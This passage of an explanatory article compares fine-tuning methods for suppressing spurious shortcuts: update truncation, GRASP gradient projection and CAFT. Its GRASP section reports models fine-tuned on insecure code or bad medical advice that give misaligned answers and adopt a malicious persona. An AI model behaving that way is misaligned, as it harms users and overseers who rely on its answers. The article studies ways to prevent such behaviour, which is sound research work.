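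They tested this on three language models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights and four datasets with natural, imperfect shortcuts. One was CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain groups often accompany the label "toxic". They measured the gap in accuracy between the groups of examples that fit the shortcut and those that do not. Their headline result is that truncation reduced this gap on CivilComments by up to fivefold while lowering accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. However, the largest reduction within that limit in their detailed results is 68%, or about threefold. The gap shrank by at least 23% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

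To check whether the order of the terms mattered, Sun and Troitskii also kept only the weakest terms or a random selection, and accuracy fell sooner relative to the gap. They also trained models with LoRA, which limits the number of terms from the start, but these models did not combine high accuracy with a small gap in the same way. They conclude that fine-tuning places the task mainly in the strong terms and the shortcut in the weak ones. They accept that truncation may also work partly by moving the model back towards its original state, and they did not examine the individual terms directly.

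Sun and Troitskii tested perfect confounding by adding a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. The fine-tuned model followed the marker, so it was right only about 51% of the time on balanced test data. Truncation to 5% of the terms removed the shortcut by undoing most of the fine-tuning. This raised accuracy to 87%, almost the 88% that the original model had achieved without any fine-tuning.

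Both the marker and sentiment predicted the training labels, although Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only signal the model could learn from this dataset. The original model could already recognise sentiment, so it had little left to learn about sentiment from fine-tuning. If the labels had been arbitrary letters instead of "positive" and "negative", the original model could not have matched each sentiment to its letter, and returning to that model would not have solved the task.

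Truncating an update requires a value of k but no description of the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii report the value that reduced the gap most without exceeding their limit on lost accuracy. Finding that value requires test examples from both sides of the shortcut, so a developer who knew nothing about the shortcut could not choose k this way.

### Finding a spurious correlation without labels

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the shortcut at the opposite end of the update. Their method, GRASP, begins with an ordinary LoRA fine-tuning run and takes the strongest term, u₁v₁ᵀ, from the update at each place where LoRA adds weights. It then discards the fine-tuned model and trains a new one from the original weights. At each step, it removes the part of the gradient g that would rebuild the strongest term:

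g′ = g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

CAFT blocks the concept in the activations, but GRASP does not, so the model can still use what it learned about the concept before fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning can hardly increase the model's reliance on the concept in this direction.

No labels identify the shortcut, so assumptions have to do so. The shortcut must push the weights in nearly the same direction in every example. The task must involve many different skills, so that its effect is spread over many directions. The shortcut's push must also be much stronger than the task's. Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest term approximates the shortcut. Apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, the match is at least

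1 − 2m / (a√r)

where a is the average strength of the shortcut's push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. A perfect match is 1. If the shortcut is five times as strong as the task and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If they are equally strong and r is 1, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing.

The main test used a coding model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned to write insecure code. The figures are percentages. The first column excludes incoherent answers, and the second shows how well the model learned its training task.

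| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on new coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient blocking with a labelled direction, two passes through the data | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP removed the misaligned answers while the model still learned to write insecure code. Without the filter for incoherent answers, ordinary fine-tuning gave 59.1% misaligned answers and GRASP gave 0.0%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues seem to have taken the CAFT figures from the earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of CAFT's apparent disadvantage. The comparison with a labelled direction is more controlled, though the number of training passes differs. The labelled-direction method gave 0.6% misaligned answers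 after one pass, but misalignment returned with further training.

On a smaller model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The third test used financial advice from Reddit, where 70% of the documents leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it to only 0.397. Both methods made the financial advice less substantial. The original model scored 1.69 out of 5, compared with 0.99 after GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning.

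Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the malicious persona as present in every example of the insecure-code data. The co-occurrence is perfect, as in the Spanish answers in capitals, but these data do not test whether GRASP can choose between two features that predict the same labels. The company's classifier would probably violate the assumptions, because telling code from prose may affect the activations as consistently as telling Spanish from English. Both features contribute to the single direction u + v in the class-mean calculation, and blocking that direction would prevent the classifier from learning either feature.

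GRASP's success suggests that the shortcut lies in the strongest part of the update, while Sun and Troitskii place it in the weakest. Both findings could be right if the strongest part represents whatever pattern is most consistent across the training examples. In CivilComments, that pattern may be the task, since the shortcut holds only some of the time. In fine-tuning on insecure code, it may be a malicious persona, since the code is insecure in many different ways. The experiments also used different kinds of fine-tuning, and neither team tested both methods on the same model and data.

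### Whether a method can supply the missing information

A term's position in the update therefore cannot show whether the term is the intended concept or the shortcut. This leads to the general objection that when two features predict every training label equally well, no method can select the intended one without information from outside the data.

Suppose two companies fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same passages, with Spanish code labelled X and English prose labelled Y. One company wants to detect code and the other wants to detect Spanish. Any method that uses only the passages, the labels and the model will give both companies the same classifier, apart from random variation. On the conflict cells (English code and Spanish prose), every answer that is correct for one company is wrong for the other. The two companies' accuracies there therefore add up to 100%, so no such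 method can average more than 50% across them.

The successful methods are consistent with this argument, because each one adds information. Counterexamples add it through their labels, while inoculation prompts and CAFT add it through a person's decision about which trait or direction is unwanted. GRASP adds the assumption that the shortcut is the strong and consistent part of the update and the task is the varied part. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also advise developers to inspect the directions that GRASP finds and judge whether to remove them, which again relies on a person's knowledge of the task.

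An assumption of this kind can still be useful. If developers usually want the more varied of two patterns, a method that suppresses the more consistent one will help more often than it harms. The argument about the two companies rules out a method that works for every possible intention, but developers have some intentions more often than others. The argument also does not apply to datasets like CivilComments, where some training examples contradict the shortcut and a method can make better use of them.

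The information can also take much less work to obtain than a new dataset. An engineer who notices that all the code is in Spanish could identify the language direction for CAFT without collecting any new passages. But ruling out language does not fully specify what the company wants. If the Spanish team also indents every file in the same unusual way, a classifier that can no longer use language may learn to detect the indentation. English code with ordinary indentation, labelled "code", would penalise both shortcuts, even if nobody had noticed the indentation.
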